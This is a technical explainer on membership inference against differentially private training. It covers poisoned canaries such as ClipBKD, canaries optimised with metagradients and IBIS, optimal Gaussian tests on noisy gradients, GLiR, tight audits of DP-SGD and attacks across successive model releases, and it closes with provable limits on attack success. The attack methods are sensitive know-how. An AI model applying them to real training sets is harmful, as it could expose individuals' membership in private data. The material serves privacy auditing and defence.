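| Data | Starting parameters | Formal ε | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Fixed | No noise | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Clothing | Random | No noise | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
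| Clothing | Fixed | 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Clothing | Random | 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Shopping | Random | No noise | 1.52 | 3.08 | 4.52 |
| Shopping | Random | 4 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The attack was perfect at every clipping norm when the starting parameters were fixed and no noise was added. With random starting parameters, tighter clipping made the attack much weaker on the clothing pictures, probably because training with a small clipping norm moves the parameters only a short way, so the differences between starting points hide the planted record's effect. The shopping models trained for longer and at a higher learning rate, which left less trace of the starting point.

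The formal ε does not reflect this, because it depends on σ and not on C. The developer could not have detected it from accuracy either, since all the clothing models scored between 96% and 98%. An attacker does not normally know a model's random initial parameters, but a developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from parameters that anyone can download, which is closer to the fixed-start case.

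ClipBKD is derived for logistic regression, where the gradient points along the input, so the derivation is only a rough guide to deep networks. When part of the network was pretrained, the team could not plant the chosen direction directly and had to search for an image whose internal features lay along the low-variance directions.

### Designing canaries for clipped training

ClipBKD needs hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for a large model. Newer audits often use about 1,000 different canaries in a single run, include each with 50% probability, and count how many the auditor correctly classifies as included or excluded. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that ClipBKD was ineffective in one-run audits. It produces one good canary, but a one-run audit needs many that don't interfere with each other.

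Canaries can be optimised with metagradients, which measure how a small change to something fixed before training, here a canary's pixels, would alter the trained model's results. The auditor trains a model with a random half of the canaries and computes the difference in loss between the included and excluded halves. The auditor then works backwards through the whole training run to find how each pixel affects that difference, adjusts the pixels to widen it, and repeats the process with a new random split.

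This loop trains a small network with ordinary SGD, without clipping or noise. The canaries still worked against larger networks trained with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10 with a formal ε of 8, they gave an empirical epsilon of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for random training images and 0.23 for mislabelled ones. When the developer had pre-trained the network on public data, the figures were 1.21, 0.69 and 0.63. At ε = 1, no type of canary revealed much.

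Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, built clipping into the design itself. Their method, IBIS, adjusts 1,000 canaries so that a model trained on them gives each a lower loss than a model trained without them, and penalises canaries whose internal representations overlap. To do this it must predict how a changed pixel will alter the trained model. Ordinary training settles where the average gradient is zero. Training with clipping and no noise settles at a different point, where the average clipped gradient is zero:

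(1/n) × Σ Clip_C[∇ loss(θ, z)] = 0.

The clipping-aware version of IBIS differentiates this equation, including the clipping. Calculus shows what difference that makes. Suppose a gradient g is longer than C and points in direction u. A small change d to the gradient changes its clipped version by

(C / ‖g‖) × (d − (u · d) u).

When a gradient g is longer than the clipping threshold C, clipping removes any change to g along its own direction. If g has length 10 and C is 1, a pixel change that only lengthens g to 11 has no effect on training, but a change of length 1 perpendicular to g moves the clipped gradient by about 0.1. An optimiser that ignored clipping would use some of its pixel changes to lengthen gradients that are already longer than C.

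Allowing for clipping raised the average empirical epsilon from 0.72 to 0.98 over 15 runs against a CIFAR-10 model trained at ε = 10. The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.38, larger than the gain, so this is only modest evidence that the adaptation helps. Metagradient canaries, designed without any clipping, reached 0.86 in the same comparison, mislabelled images 0.45 and random images 0.21. At ε = 4 the metagradient canaries did slightly better than IBIS, though again within the spread. IBIS has a clearer advantage in computation. The version aimed at non-private CIFAR-10 models takes 1.2 hours, compared with 96 to 120 hours for metagradients.

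The leakage measured with these canaries is nowhere near the formal bound of ε = 10. Without clipping, noise or data augmentation, an auditor detected every IBIS canary and every mislabelled image at a 5% false-positive rate. Under DP-SGD at ε = 10, it detected only 9.4% of the IBIS canaries and 6.5% of the mislabelled images.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested canaries designed only to have the longest possible gradient. These beat the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10, matched them on CIFAR-100 and did worse on two simpler datasets. A plausible explanation for their success is that gradients shrink as a model learns a record, and a gradient that starts out far longer than the clipping threshold C stays above C for more of the training. Clipping discards the extra length at each step, but the canary contributes the maximum amount for more steps.

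### How the choice of C affects canaries

A large clipping threshold C means more noise, while a small C distorts the gradients and slows learning. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of C affects an audit. For each audit, they trained 2,500 models by fine-tuning the last layer of a pre-trained image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For half of the models, a canary replaced a chosen training record, and the auditor tried to tell the two groups apart.

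Some of the canaries were gradients that the auditor inserted directly. To build one, the auditor finds the parameter that changes least during training, which is another way of finding a quiet direction, then sets its entry in the gradient to C and all the others to zero. The gradient has length C, so clipping never shortens it, and the shift relative to the noise is C / (σC) = 1/σ whatever C is. Consistent with this, the choice of C hardly affected these audits.

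Other canaries were pictures, either crafted or picked from real data, and audits with these became much weaker as the clipping limit C rose. The length of a picture's gradient depends on the model. If that length is 1 and σ is 1, the shift is one standard deviation of the noise at C = 1 but a quarter of one at C = 4, because the noise grows with C while the gradient stays the same length. Mislabelled pictures were less sensitive to C, perhaps because their gradients are long enough to reach a higher limit.

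The starting parameters probably explain most of why this result differs from ClipBKD's on the clothing pictures, where a larger C made the attack stronger. Pradhan and colleagues began every run of this experiment from the same parameters, so a larger C could not help the canary stand out from the variation between random starts. With a fixed start and a formal ε of 4, ClipBKD also weakened slightly as C grew, from 0.89 to 0.71.

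Only somebody who can alter the training process, such as a participant in federated learning or an auditor working with the developer, can insert a gradient. In a network trained from scratch on shopping records, gradient canaries still leaked almost as much as the theory allows, but altered records used as canaries gave much weaker results. An audit that uses only records can therefore miss leakage that the training procedure permits.

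### Clipping without noise

Clipping makes attacks harder, so a developer might use it without adding noise. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) tests this on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The paper applies several attacks to a four-layer network trained on 10,000 records, with and without clipping gradients at a norm of 2. The population attack compares the target model's loss on a record with its loss on other records. The reference-model attack compares that loss with the loss other models give the same record. The distillation attack also uses other models, but trains them to imitate the target.

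| Measure | No clipping | Clipping at norm 2, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy on fresh records | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| AUC, population attack | 0.687 | 0.656 |
| AUC, reference-model attack | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| AUC, distillation attack | 0.768 | 0.717 |

The attacker adapted to the defence by training its models the same way as the target, including clipping. But it had 999 models for each unclipped target and only 29 for each clipped one, which may explain part of the fall in the last two rows. The population attack needs no extra models, so its drop of about 0.03 is the clearest sign that clipping itself reduced leakage. The reduction was small, and accuracy on fresh records fell by nearly four points. In other experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone weakened LiRA significantly.

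Whatever such experiments find, clipping without noise carries no formal guarantee. Fix the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Training is then deterministic, so a dataset D always produces one model, and the same dataset without one record, D′, will generally produce another. Let S contain only the model that D produces. The differential-privacy inequality becomes

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

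which fails for every ε unless δ is 1, and a δ of 1 promises nothing. This is so however small C is.

Random batches and random starting points add uncertainty in practice, but that uncertainty isn't guaranteed to be large in the direction of a particular record's gradient. ClipBKD works by finding a direction where it is small. With a fixed start and no noise, ClipBKD scored perfectly at both C = 0.5 and C = 2, even though the runs drew their batches at random.

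Some attacks work just as well when gradients are clipped. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs other participants' training text, which also reveals membership. In a test with a small language model and a set of film-review sentences, it recovered 100 of 128 records exactly. It still recovered 100 when the shared gradient was clipped, because clipping rescales a gradient without changing its direction. Adding Gaussian noise reduced the number to zero at every noise level tested.

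## How does an attacker who sees the noisy gradients test for membership?

An attacker who has per-step access and knows σ and C can derive the best membership test against DP-SGD without training shadow models. In the simplest case, the test distinguishes between two normal distributions, and its power depends only on how many standard deviations separate their means.

### One step

Suppose the attacker knows every other record in the batch. The test for a target record then takes four calculations:

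1. Recover the noisy sum of gradients from the change in the parameters: G = (θ_before − θ_after) × L / η.
2. Compute the other records' clipped gradients at θ_before and subtract them from G. Call the remainder R.
3. Compute the target's own clipped gradient, ḡ, at θ_before.
4. Measure how far R extends in the direction of ḡ, in units of the noise: t = (ḡ · R) / (σC‖ḡ‖).

If the batch did not contain the target, R is pure noise, and t has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it did, R is ḡ plus noise, and t has the same standard deviation but a mean of

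μ = ‖ḡ‖ / (σC).

The attacker can reduce R, which may have millions of entries, to the single number t without losing any information about membership. The noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between directions, so the part of R perpendicular to ḡ has the same distribution with or without the target. The log-likelihood ratio is μt − μ²/2, which rises with t, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test has a higher true positive rate than a threshold on t at the same false positive rate.

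To allow a false-positive rate of α, the attacker sets the threshold at z, the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability α. This is 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. A member exceeds the threshold with probability

TPR = Φ(μ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. With σ = 1 and a gradient clipped to length C, μ is 1 and the TPR at a 1% FPR is 9.2%, as in the earlier example of a gradient of length 10. A gradient only half as long as C gives μ = 0.5 and a TPR of 3.4%. Records that the model already fits well are therefore harder to detect, because their gradients are short and the noise stays the same.

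### Many steps

The developer draws fresh noise at every step, so the log-likelihood ratios from different steps add up. The separations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

The attacker recomputes the target's gradient at each step, since the parameters have changed, and weights each t by its own μ. The table gives the results for σ = 1 when every batch contains the full dataset.

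| Steps and gradient length | μ | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, half of C | 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| One step, C | 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Ten steps, half of C | 1.58 | 23% | 6.6% |
| Ten steps, C | 3.16 | 80% | 53% |

If the gradient stays at length C, the separation after T steps is √T/σ. To limit it to 1 after 100 steps, a developer needs σ = 10.

### Random batches

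In practice DP-SGD puts each record into a batch with some small probability q. For a member, t then comes from a mixture: its mean is μ when the batch happens to contain the record and 0 when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for one step averages over the two cases:

Λ = 1 − q + q × exp(μt − μ²/2).

For one step, the best test is still a threshold on t, with TPR = (1 − q)α + qΦ(μ − z). At q = 1% and μ = 1, the TPR at a 1% FPR is 1.08%, hardly better than the 1% from guessing.

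Over many steps, an attacker who adapts to the mixture finds more members than one who ignores it. The attacker who ignores it adds up the values of t, most of which contain only noise. The one who adapts adds up log Λ, which gives most of the weight to the few steps where t is large, when the record probably took part. With 10,000 steps, σ = 1, q = 1% and a gradient that stays at length C, adding up t finds about 9% of members at a 1% FPR, and adding up log Λ finds about 15%.

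The second figure comes from an approximation for long runs,

μ_total ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

which gives 1.31 here. It works well with these numbers, but Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, warn that approximations of this kind can badly underestimate the privacy loss in other settings. They compute the loss numerically instead.

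This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the batches. In the same run, a member takes part in about 100 steps. An attacker who knew which 100 would have a separation of √100 = 10 and could identify the record almost with certainty. A developer who goes through the data in a predictable order lets the attacker work out which steps those are.

### When the other gradients are unknown

An attacker who doesn't know the rest of the batch can subtract the average gradient, but the batch's gradient still varies around that average, much more in some directions than in others.

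In the ClipBKD example, the sum of the other gradients has a standard deviation of 10 in the noisy direction and 0.5 in the quiet one. If the added noise has standard deviation σC = 1, the total variances are 101 and 1.25. Suppose a target's clipped gradient differs from the average one by 0.6 in the noisy direction and 0.8 in the quiet one. Most of the variance in a plain projection onto the target's gradient then comes from the noisy direction. A better score divides the projection's term in each direction by that direction's variance before adding the terms.

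| Attacker | μ | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the other gradients and subtracts them | 1 | 9.2% |
| Subtracts the average, plain projection | 0.16 | 1.5% |
| Subtracts the average, divides by the variance | 0.72 | 5.4% |

With many correlated directions, the same idea needs a matrix:

score = (ḡ − m)ᵀ (bK + σ²C²I)⁻¹ (G − bm).

Here b is the batch size, m and K are the average and covariance of the other records' clipped gradients, and I is the identity matrix, which represents noise of equal strength in every direction. The gain from the weighting shrinks as the developer adds noise, because the noise evens out the differences between directions. If σC rises to 10 in the example, the separation is 0.086 for the plain score and 0.090 for the weighted score.

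*Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, the source of the covariance score described earlier, derives the score's power when the attacker sees the average of n records. The formula is again Φ(μ − z), where μ² is the target's squared Mahalanobis distance divided by n. This distance measures how far a record lies from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. The paper tested the formula on simulated averages of 1,000 records with 5,000 yes-or-no attributes each. For the easiest target, μ² was 7.75, which by the formula gives a TPR of 68% at a 1% FPR. Noise equivalent to a standard deviation of 1 on every attribute of every record cut μ² to 1.47 and the TPR to 13%. Averaging a random tenth of the records instead cut μ² to 0.77 and the TPR to 7%. The simulated attacks followed the predicted curves closely.

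In these simulations, using a tenth of the records divides μ by about 3. In the mixture with fixed noise, giving a record a one-in-ten chance of joining each batch reduces μ by more than that when σ is large, because the record's shift becomes ten times rarer while the noise stays the same. Averaging over fewer records gives each one more weight, which makes up for part of the loss.

The same analysis covers an attacker who has only an approximate copy of the record. The separation is multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true record and the copy, measured after subtracting the average and allowing for the covariance. This also applies to the one-step test, with θ as the angle between the true gradient and the attacker's guess. If cos θ is 0.8, the true positive rate of the ten-step attack in the first table drops from 80% to 58% at a 1% FPR, so an attacker can get a gradient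 somewhat wrong and still have a useful test.

The paper compared the weighted score with the plain projection on real data during one pass of ordinary SGD with batches of 64. It used a single linear layer trained on Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for the training records with the highest, middle and lowest Mahalanobis distances.

| Target | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, weighted | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, weighted |
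|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest distance | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Middle distance | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Lowest distance | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The developer in these tests neither clipped gradients nor added noise, and the attacker estimated the covariance from 1,000 of the training records, which an outsider wouldn't have. The figures show how much the weighting can help, but they probably overstate the gain against DP-SGD.

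The covariance is also hard to compute with because it has one row and one column per parameter, so the paper's attack covers only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,080 parameters. A 4,080 × 4,080 covariance estimated from 1,000 gradients has rank at most 1,000, so it has no ordinary inverse and the attacker has to stabilise it. Against DP-SGD, the attacker can make the matrix invertible by adding the known noise variance, σ²C², to every diagonal entry.

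### GLiR and the covariance score

Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, had earlier derived a test from the same starting point. Their gradient likelihood ratio attack, GLiR, also needs no shadow models. It measures how far the batch's average gradient A lies from the target's gradient g:

S = (b − 1) × (A − g)ᵀ K⁻¹ (A − g).

A batch's noisy gradient tends to lie slightly closer to the target's gradient if the batch contains the target. GLiR measures this distance with a statistic S, which follows a non-central chi-squared distribution if the target is absent, and flags the target as a member if S is unusually small for that distribution.

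The two scores are nearly the same test. Writing A − g as (A − m) − (g − m) and multiplying out the square gives three terms. The first is the product of A − m and g − m, weighted by K⁻¹, which is the covariance score. The second depends only on g and is constant for a given target. The third, the squared length of A − m, doesn't involve the target. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* gives the exact likelihood ratio for Gaussian data when the target replaces one record in a batch, and that ratio also includes the third term, in the same proportion as GLiR. For one target and one step on Gaussian data, GLiR is therefore the exact test, and the covariance score is its limit for large batches. In a batch of 64, the third term accounts for less than 1% of the variance of S for a typical record, so the two scores should perform almost equally well.

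The bigger difference is in how they compare records. GLiR turns S into a tail probability, so a single threshold gives every record the same false-positive rate. A single threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false positives on records that are easy to detect, which finds more members overall. The gain can be small. With one record at μ = 3.16 and another at μ = 0.5, a 1% false-positive rate on each finds 42% of members on average, while the best split of the same total finds 43%.

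The papers also justify their use of Gaussians differently. Leemann and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem for the average of a batch. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* objects that this argument is rigorous only if individual gradients are Gaussian, because a single record's influence vanishes in the limit. Its own proof avoids that assumption but requires independent coordinates, which neural network gradients don't have. The dispute matters less for DP-SGD, because the noise the developer adds is exactly Gaussian.

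Leemann and colleagues also conclude that ordinary SGD gives members some protection without added noise. The other records in the batch provide randomness, so a developer may need less noise than differential privacy would require for the same trade-off between the attacker's errors. They assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the data, and that the training set and the target come from the same population. These assumptions are reasonable for hospital records that only trusted staff can enter. The protection fails against an attacker who can subtract the gradients of the rest of the batch, because nothing then hides the target's gradient. It is also weaker for an unusual record if its gradient points in a direction where the other gradients hardly vary.

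### Gradient canaries and the tight audits of 2023

An auditor can create the simple two-Gaussian case by choosing the gradient. In 2021, *Adversary Instantiation* showed that attacks could nearly reach the theoretical privacy limit of DP-SGD, but only on an artificial dataset that was empty apart from the canary. On CIFAR-10 with a formal ε of 8, the same approach gave an empirical ε below 1. This left open whether ordinary data made DP-SGD safer or the audit was too weak.

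Nasr and colleagues settled the question in favour of a weak audit. Their canary is a gradient with the value C in one position and zeros everywhere else. At each training step the auditor does the following:

1. Draw two random batches, clip their gradients, sum them and add fresh noise to each sum.
2. Add the canary to the second sum.
3. Take the dot product of the canary with each sum, which gives one score without the canary and one with it.
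4. Update the model with the first sum and go on to the next step.

Few real gradients have much weight in that one position, so the dot product removes nearly all of the other records' influence. After rescaling, the scores have mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it, and the noise has standard deviation σ in both cases. Each step provides a pair of observations, so one audited run takes about as much compute as two ordinary ones.

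They also changed the calculation of the empirical epsilon. The older method inserts the attack's error rates directly into the (ε, δ) inequality. The inequality is tight for Gaussian noise only at very low error rates, and observing such rare errors takes an enormous number of trials. In their example, the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1, judged at a false-positive rate of 23%, gives an empirical epsilon of only 0.3. The new method uses the known shape of the noise and estimates μ from common errors:

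μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where FNR is the share of members that the attack misses, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and both rates are upper confidence limits. If those limits are 16% and 50%, for example, μ is at least 1. The auditor then converts μ into ε. In a test on the artificial dataset, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate, while the older method needed 100 million.

The table gives their results at 95% confidence for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and on random pixels with random labels, and for a network trained on the Purchase shopping records.

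| Formal ε | CIFAR-10, older method | CIFAR-10, Gaussian method | Purchase, Gaussian method | Random pixels, Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 3.14 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 7.14 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 12.42 | 13.14 |

A Bayesian version of the calculation came closer still, giving 7.09 on CIFAR-10 at a formal ε of 8. The results hardly depend on the data, as the formula for μ predicts for a gradient of length C in a quiet direction. But the attacks measured single steps, and the auditors used composition theory to turn the result into an ε for the whole run. The figures are therefore direct evidence only that each step leaks about as much as the theory allows.

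Random batches made the audits harder. When the canary joined a batch with probability 1/4, two standard theoretical curves predicted more leakage than was measured over 10,000 observations, especially at high false-positive rates. In most of their other experiments, Nasr and colleagues put the canary into every batch, which avoids mixing batches with and without it and makes the choice of threshold almost irrelevant.

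An auditor who can insert only records has less control over μ, but can adjust an image's pixels until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the average gradient. On the wide residual network, such images gave nearly tight estimates for formal ε below 10, but on a simpler convolutional network the estimates fell well short of the formal ε. Using only the first 250 of 2,500 steps gave a higher estimate than using the whole run, probably because the image's gradient shrinks below C as the model learns the image, which lowers μ.

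The audits can also find mistakes in DP-SGD code. Nasr and colleagues put three errors into a program with a stated ε of 1.27:

- The program clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. The Gaussian audit gave an empirical epsilon above 35. Older audits also noticed a violation but put it below 10, which might suggest that some privacy was left.
- The program reused 100 fixed noise vectors. The Gaussian audit detected this, and two of the three older methods did not. Example code for JAX, a machine-learning library, had once contained a similar error.
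- The program added too little noise. The Gaussian audit detected a true ε of 1.57, while the older methods missed even 2.17.

Because the audit tests one step at a time, it would probably miss an error in how the program draws its batches.

### Following a model through its releases

Outsiders rarely see every gradient, but they often see successive versions of a model. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, posted in February 2026, adapts the Gaussian test to use these versions. It assumes that training happens in phases, each on new data, and that the developer releases the parameters after every phase. The attacker tests whether a target was in the data for a particular phase. The date a person signed up for a service, for example, might indicate which phase to test.

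If the target can only have been in one phase, only the change in the parameters during that phase carries evidence. The paper calls this isolation. Every other change has the same distribution whether or not the target was a member, so its factor in the likelihood ratio is 1. A running average makes this easy to see. If the developer publishes the average of all data after each batch, the attacker can recover the average of batch k alone:

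batch average = k × (average after k batches) − (k − 1) × (average after k − 1 batches).

An attacker who sees only the final average after T batches has to detect the same record among T times as many records, which divides the separation μ by about √T. For a record with μ = 3.16 in its own batch, averaging over ten batches reduces μ to about 1, which lowers the TPR at a 1% FPR from 80% to 9%.

An attacker who doesn't know the phase can test every phase and keep the highest score, or average the likelihood ratios across phases. Testing more phases creates more chances for a false alarm, so the attacker needs a stricter threshold. With ten phases and μ = 3, an attacker who knows the phase finds 75% of members at a 1% FPR, while one who takes the highest score finds 47%.

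For trained models, the test applies the covariance-weighted score to the change between two releases. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier was trained on public Fashion-MNIST images and then updated ten times on private ones, with the auditor seeing the parameters after each update. Without noise, the test had an AUC of about 1.0, while attacks that compared losses reached about 0.80 and 0.65. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the test's AUC fell to 0.60 and those of the loss-based attacks fell to between 0.51 and 0.53.

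A second experiment was closer to a series of real releases. It split 2,500 steps of DP-SGD into five phases of 500 steps and released the model after each. The auditor chose the most unusual of 1,000 real images as the canary and played 1,900 rounds of the game. The table gives the AUC, followed by the empirical epsilon.

| Attack | Formal ε = 1 | Formal ε = 4 | Formal ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test, phase known | 0.535 / 0.06 | 0.595 / 0.30 | 0.623 / 0.49 |
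| Sequential test, phase unknown | 0.537 / 0.02 | 0.592 / 0.31 | 0.608 / 0.41 |
| Difference in loss, phase known | 0.523 / 0.00 | 0.529 / 0.02 | 0.534 / 0.10 |
| LiRA on the final model | 0.515 / 0.00 | 0.501 / 0.00 | 0.509 / 0.00 |

The sequential test beats the others, but its 0.49 is far below the 5.80 that the 2023 audit reached on CIFAR-10 at the same formal ε. The auditor in the 2026 experiment saw only one release for every 500 steps and treated those steps as a single large step. It also had to use a real image instead of a gradient of length C, and its covariance left out the clipping and the added noise. The experiment didn't test these differences separately, so the figures may be low partly because its designers had not adapted the score as far as they could.

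In the five-phase experiment, the audit was stronger when the canary entered in a later phase, perhaps because typical gradients had become small by then and the canary stood out more. In a separate linear regression experiment, the canary's timing made little difference to the sequential test.

Isolation fails if the target stays in the data for later phases, if the attacker hasn't seen the release just before the target entered, or if the optimiser carries earlier gradients forward. Many optimisers do this through momentum, which mixes previous updates into each new one. An attacker who sees every step and knows the momentum setting can subtract the contribution of earlier updates, but this isn't possible with only one release every few hundred steps.

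## What limit does differential privacy set on every attack?

Attacks on DP-SGD get stronger as the attacker learns more about the batches and builds a better score, but only up to a limit that the developer can calculate before training. The limit follows in a few lines from the definition of differential privacy.

### From epsilon to a cap on the true-positive rate

Let D be a dataset that contains the target record and D′ the same dataset without it. Whatever method the attacker uses, there is some set S of training outcomes that lead to the answer "member". The attack's error rates are then

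TPR = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and FPR = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality that defines (ε, δ)-differential privacy covers every set S, so it covers this one:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the outcomes outside S, with D and D′ exchanged, gives another cap:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR).

Both caps hold at once, so the lower one is the limit. The table gives it for δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
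|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 and a 0.1% FPR, an attacker's true positive rate can be at most about 2.7 times that of random guessing. At ε = 8 and the same FPR, the bound allows an almost perfect attack. It starts to limit the attacker only at FPRs below about 0.03%.

### Why denoising doesn't help

The derivation holds however the attacker gets from the released output to an answer. The attacker might filter the noise out of the gradients, train shadow models, or fit a Bayesian model of the gradients before the developer added noise. These are all post-processing, meaning calculations that start from the released output and don't use the private data again. Each one only changes which outcomes belong to S, so the caps also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Denoising can still turn a poor attack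 into a good one by bringing it closer to the limit.

Side information doesn't get an attacker past the limit either. The definition holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it already allows for an attacker who knows every record except the target. Even if the attacker already strongly believes that the target is a member, the released output can multiply their odds of membership by at most e^ε when δ is negligible. An attacker who starts with a 10% probability of membership can reach at most 23% at ε = 1, or 86% at ε = 4.

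The limit rises if the attacker gets something else computed from the same data, such as a second model. The ε values of two releases add up in the worst case, so two models with ε = 1 each allow a TPR of up to 0.74% at a 0.1% FPR.

### Tighter bounds for membership

The caps above have to hold for the leakiest procedure that satisfies a given ε and δ. DP-SGD leaks less than that, so the caps are loose for it. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) therefore bounds the attacker's advantage directly from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

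An attack's largest possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the record, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two. For DP-SGD, the worst case is provably a record whose clipped gradient always has length C and always points the same way. The attacker then has to distinguish pure noise from noise with occasional shifts of fixed size, and random sampling gives an estimate of the distance between the two. An attacker can achieve this advantage on a suitably constructed run, so lowering the bound requires further assumptions about the data or the model.

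The older method converts ε and δ into a bound on the advantage:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

For a DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, Mahloujifar and colleagues put this older bound at about 0.97 and their own at about 0.36. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the limit on attack accuracy falls from about 98% to 68%.

The same thing happens at low false-positive rates. The next table compares the general caps with the best possible attack when the developer uses full batches and just enough Gaussian noise to satisfy each ε at δ = 0.00001. The figures for the best attack come from the Gaussian power formula.

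| ε | TPR at 0.1% FPR: general cap | TPR at 0.1% FPR: best attack | Advantage: general cap | Advantage: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% | 0.999 | 0.60 |

A developer who publishes only "ε = 8" gives no useful cap on the TPR at a 0.1% FPR, but also publishing the noise and batch settings may give quite a good one. This is because a run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and some pairs give a lower cap than others. For instance, the noise in the ε = 4 row also satisfies ε = 2 with δ of about 0.013, which lowers the cap from 5.5% to 2.0%.

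A bound on the advantage is much less informative at low FPRs. At a 0.1% FPR, an advantage of 0.36 allows a TPR of up to 36.1%, while the general cap allows only 5.5%.

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, replaced the random sampling with a formula. With sampling rate q and T steps,

advantage ≤ erf(q√T / (√2 σ)) + an error term,

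where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the Gaussian distribution. The formula treats the mixture of noise and occasional shifts as a single Gaussian, and the error term covers the difference. To keep every attack below 51% accuracy over 5,000 steps, a developer needs q of about 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, that means batches of about 70.

They compared the formula with a slower numerical calculation at a sampling rate of 0.1%. For σ of at least 1, the two differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data) and by about 0.02 at 100. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1. Its limit on the TPR is also looser at low FPRs. In one example with σ = 2 and a 1% FPR, the formula gave a limit of 3.8%, while an exact calculation gave 1.2%.

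### Choosing the noise from the attack risk

Developers usually choose a target ε, calculate the noise it requires and then convert ε into a limit on attack success. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) set the noise without first choosing ε. The developer picks a false-positive rate and the highest true-positive rate an attack may reach at that false-positive rate, and a program searches for the smallest σ that meets the target. For the same limit on attacks, this reduced the noise by up to half compared with the usual method. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points at the same limit.

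They warn against calibrating noise to a target attacker's advantage, because this reduces the noise and can allow a higher TPR at low FPRs. With a target advantage of 0.5, the TPR at a 10% FPR could be up to 30 points higher than under the usual calibration. That is the worst case over all private procedures, and the increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, posted in October, give a formula for training in which every record joins exactly one randomly chosen batch per epoch. With M batches per epoch and E epochs, the accuracy of any attack is at most

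1/2 + 1/4 × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / M)^E − 1).

The term e^(1/σ²) − 1 measures how much one step leaks if the attacker knows that the record is in that batch. Dividing by M accounts for the attacker not knowing which batch contains the record, and the power E accumulates the leakage over the epochs. With M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1.737, the formula gives 0.55. A developer can solve it for σ in about a microsecond.

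They also computed the exact limit, which takes seconds, and found that the formula overestimates the noise needed by 15% to 25% at a target accuracy of 0.55. Using the exact limit raised the models' average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points on four classification tasks.

An experiment with the settings above measured how close real attacks come to this limit. It consisted of 150 trials on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Each trial trained two models on copies of CIFAR-10 that differed in one record, a picture of a cat labelled as a deer. The attack score was the margin by which the model favoured "deer" over every other class. The score and its threshold were chosen on eight separate pilot trials.

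| Model and target record | Bound from the formula | Exact limit | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mislabelled cat | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.513 |
| ResNet-18, ClipBKD canary | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.510 |
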